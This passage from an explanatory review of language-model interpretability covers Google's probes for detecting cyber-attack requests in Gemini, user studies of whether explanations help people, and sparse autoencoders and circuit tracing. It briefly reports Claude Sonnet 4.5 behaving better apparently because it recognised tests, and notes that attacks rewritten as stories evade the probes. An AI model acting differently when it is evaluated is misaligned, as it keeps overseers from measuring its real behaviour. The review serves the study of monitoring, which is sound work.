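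Full understanding is a long way off. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available tests of faithfulness, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. Gao's team can now explain some simple behaviours with about six attention channels and neurons, whereas a 2022 explanation of a similar behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But the team trained new, sparser networks to get this result, and hasn't yet shown that it carries over to existing models. One reply to the essay argues that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that networks often compensate for a disabled component, which makes experiments on them hard to interpret.

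*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for judging methods by results. It recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without understanding in detail how the model recognised a test.

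Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. This is a good argument, because researchers can easily spend years improving a measure that has little to do with any practical problem. But success on a task can also mislead. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss models that lie more carefully.

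The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gao wants measurable tests, and the DeepMind team counts finding a model's hidden goal as a task. They differ mainly over how much a good score is worth when nobody knows what produced it. That depends on how closely future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Differences between the two were also the main practical problem for Google's probes.

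### Detecting cyber-attacks from Gemini's activations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. They developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

Such requests are hard to distinguish from harmless ones. A student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer might ask Gemini to look for security holes in their own code. Google could have a second language model read every prompt, but using one as capable as the first might double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

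They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, mostly short prompts, using activations from one layer halfway through the network. Real prompts can be far longer. The harmless long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. To make long attacks, they put a harmful request before, after or in the middle of similar code. Training on long prompts was possible but took 22 times the resources, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

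#### A short signal in a long prompt

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 10 belong to a harmful request and score 5, while the other 9,990 score −1. The average is (50 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.994, so a probe with a threshold of 0 would let the prompt through. The maximum is 5, however much harmless code surrounds the request.

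Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe called MultiMax:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each vₕ is a learned direction, called a head. For each head, the probe takes the highest score of any token along that direction, then adds up these maximum scores. Different heads can therefore respond to different signs of an attack.

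Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they have more chances to contain a harmless token that scores highly by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing this, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts would trigger a false alarm, compared with about 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

The researchers chose a compromise probe for further tests. It slides a 10-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, and uses the highest average. With equal weights, a window covering the 10 harmful tokens in the example scores 5, while a window with one stray token at 5 and nine at −1 scores −0.4.

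These are some of the error rates, in per cent:

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 0.4 | 30.50 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 |

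The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of the long attacks in Kramár and colleagues' results. It raised no false alarms on long prompts, although they write that it raises too many.

The new designs consistently improved on the older ones when each probe was retrained from 100 random starting points, although the differences between the best new designs were too small to rank them. An automated search in which a language model proposed about 2,500 designs also arrived at taking maxima.

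#### Weighing the errors

To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates e into a weighted average:

total error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

They give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. Ordinary prompts get the most weight because nearly all real prompts are harmless.

The published total error on the test data is 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the cheaper Flash-Lite. But these totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, and the stated weight is 5. With the stated weights, the error would be about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash. The probe has a lower error than Flash-Lite with either weighting. The paper describes its probes as better than language models, but these results don't support that for Flash. They show that a probe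 can come fairly close to Flash at a tiny fraction of the cost.

#### Passing on the uncertain cases

A cascade combines the two detectors. If s is the probe's score, the rule is

- s ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: ask the language model
- s ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as an attack

With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, a prompt scoring −4 would go straight through, one scoring 5 would count as an attack, and one scoring 1 would go to Flash. Flash can correct the probe only on prompts that score between the thresholds, so an attack that scores below the lower threshold still gets through.

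The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives 3%. Its total error was lower than either detector's alone, but the error bars are wide and overlap. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of typical prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so that result must come from a different setting unless the cascade passed on unusually short prompts.

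Determined attackers remain a problem, since the selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 20.65%.

#### A detector without an explanation

The Gemini probe scores the user's prompt without explaining anything the model did. Its score would be just as useful if Gemini ignored the information the probe reads. Google needs to know how often the probe is wrong on the prompts it will receive, and can measure this directly by testing it on labelled prompts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique" that works.

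A programmer whose harmless request the probe blocked would want more than a score, though, and so would an engineer working out why the first probes failed on long prompts. The engineers could find the cause of those failures by examining how the probes combined their scores, without knowing how Gemini represents cyber-attacks.

AT2 can also be useful without a full explanation, since keeping only the passages it scored highest improved a model's answers. Software uses the scores in both cases. Usefulness is harder to judge when a person has to read an explanation and decide what to do.

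### Do explanations help people?

In recent experiments, people who read written explanations, including chains of thought, usually became more confident, but their judgement improved much less.

#### Predicting the model

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a related question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the related question before and after seeing its explanation of the first answer.

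Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 5% of the possible improvement (0.020 / 0.386), by the normalised-gain formula that Mayne and colleagues used. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing each question twice, but it is still worrying that confidence rose so much more than accuracy.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Sometimes they led people away from a correct guess. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

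Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, and accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one. The model observer agreed with people on only about 60% of the questions that both had answered. Mayne and colleagues also used language models as observers, so the larger gains they found may overstate how much the same explanations would help people.

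#### Finding wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people notice that a model is wrong. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could follow but not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25:

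| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgements that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |

Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers. Arguments on both sides made them accept fewer, but each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

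Palod and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that reasoning text increases false trust. People who saw the full reasoning accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and noticeably more correct ones. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was highest in the group without any explanation, at 47.3%.

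Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they couldn't have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers. People's sense of understanding a model is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful.

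#### Trusting the right amount

Lowering people's trust in a model doesn't necessarily make them rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. In a study with 26 participants, it lowered trust in the model compared with an ordinary interface (medium effect, Cohen's d = 0.44, p = 0.015) but didn't significantly change how much participants relied on the model's answers. The researchers suggest that people may have distrusted the model but trusted the interface, and several participants had little time to edit the answers.

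*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, had more positive results. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. This shows that good explanations can help people do a task, but not that people can recognize bad ones.

The layout of an explanation could make errors easier to find. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models divide their solutions to maths problems into self-contained steps with labelled premises and results. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and correct it if it was wrong. They rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text. Such ratings don't show that readers found more errors, as the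 one-sided arguments in the exam study demonstrate, but the format does give them individual steps to check.

None of these experiments tested attention maps, probe scores or recovered programs. The case for showing those to ordinary users is therefore weaker still.

### Other ways to look inside

Researchers can also answer related questions with three other groups of methods, which are sometimes a better choice than attention, probes or programs.

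#### Input saliency

Saliency methods that use gradients need access to the model's internals. Methods that delete or replace words work on any model that returns its outputs, although Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpretation Meets Safety* that this can take a lot of computation.

A method called SHAP deals better with words that matter only in combination. It measures what a word adds to every possible selection of the other words and takes a weighted average. For one word in a 20-word prompt, that means 2¹⁹, or 524,288, selections. Practical versions estimate the average from a sample, but *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still lists the amount of computation SHAP needs among its main difficulties.

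#### Sparse autoencoders

Because a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, it can find things that nobody thought to look for. It converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths a, most of them zero, and then uses them to rebuild the activation as x̂:

a = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Da + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

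‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Given enough varied match reports, a sparse autoencoder might learn both directions from the earlier probe example, one for a short field goal and one for overtime. A researcher would then have to work out what each direction means.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed. It had expected probes built on their features to work better under distribution shift, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoder features were also no better than the simple direction from one pair of prompts at stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. But they have revealed things nobody was looking for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a person, and have helped researchers find a hidden goal. The team now recommends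 sparse autoencoders for exploration, and a purpose-built dataset when the target is known. This division seems sensible, although the team had already decided to do less work on sparse autoencoders when it made the recommendation.

#### Circuit tracing

Features alone don't show how one step leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to connect features. Anthropic used this method to find the parallel paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

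The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of features that approximates the output of the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the approximated output of that layer and every later one. They then replace the feed-forward layers with these features to get a replacement model. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

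That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt they therefore add back the replacement's errors and fix the attention weights at their original values. The outputs then match exactly, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection

If the first feature has a strength of 2 and the connection has a weight of 0.5, the first feature adds 1 to the second feature's input. An attribution graph shows all such effects, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. It can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, which together explain four-fifths as much of the behaviour as the full graph. Hundreds of nodes often remain.

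In one example, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour their first letters, and these features together raise the logit of "DAG".

An exact match on one prompt doesn't prove that the original model uses the same steps. To check, Ameisen and colleagues strengthen or weaken features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions. The two generally agreed. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended where it did. For example, "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because its main effect is on attention. Kamath and colleagues later addressed this with their method for explaining attention scores.

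Lee and colleagues found that most work on circuits still dealt with simple grammar or arithmetic, and very little dealt with real safety problems. Circuit tracing is suited to investigating one surprising answer in depth, but it is far too slow for a developer who has to monitor millions of conversations.

### Choosing a method

Access to the model often determines which kind of explanation a person can use. The public can't read the activations of a closed model, and Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can then only change the prompt, read the explanation or rerun any code the model supplies.

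Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) distinguish regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social reasons for wanting an explanation in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. For example, a regulator may need the grounds for one decision, while a developer needs to find a fault that affects thousands of decisions.

| Approach | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Strongest evidence of faithfulness | Main failure | Suitable user |
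|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention tracing | Which earlier words did the model draw on? | Attention weights and value vectors | Very low per answer; AT2 first needs about 64,000 runs | Ablating induction heads sharply reduces copying of patterns | A large weight may have little effect on the output | Developer checking which passages an answer depends on |
| Probes | Can a classifier read this property from the activations? | Activations and labelled examples | Very low once trained | Changing the property inside the model changes the output, while random changes don't | The probe detects something that only accompanies the label | Team monitoring a deployed model |
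| Executed code | How did the interpreter get this result? | Program, inputs and run log | Low | Rerunning the program gives the same result | The model may have found the answer before writing the code, and rewarding accuracy alone can encourage this | Auditor |
| Recovered programs | What procedure does the network follow? | All the weights | High | Programs derived from the weights match small networks on at least 90% of inputs | Nobody has yet decompiled a whole language model | Researcher studying small networks |
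| Input saliency | Which words affect the output? | Gradients, or only outputs if words are deleted | One backward pass to thousands of runs | Removing high-scoring words changes the output | Deletion creates unnatural text and can miss combinations | Developer debugging a prompt |
| Sparse autoencoders | What might the model represent that nobody looked for? | Activations | High to train, low to use | Removing a feature changes the output as its label predicts | Features miss part of the activation, and simpler methods often do better on a known target | Researcher looking for unexpected behaviour |
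| Circuit tracing | What steps led to this token? | Weights and activations | High to train, then slow to read | Changing features has mostly the predicted effects | The graph omits why heads attend where they do | Researcher investigating one answer |
| Written explanations | What reasons does the model give? | Output only | Very low | They help observers predict some of the model's other answers | They can persuade without being faithful | Reader who can check the answer independently |
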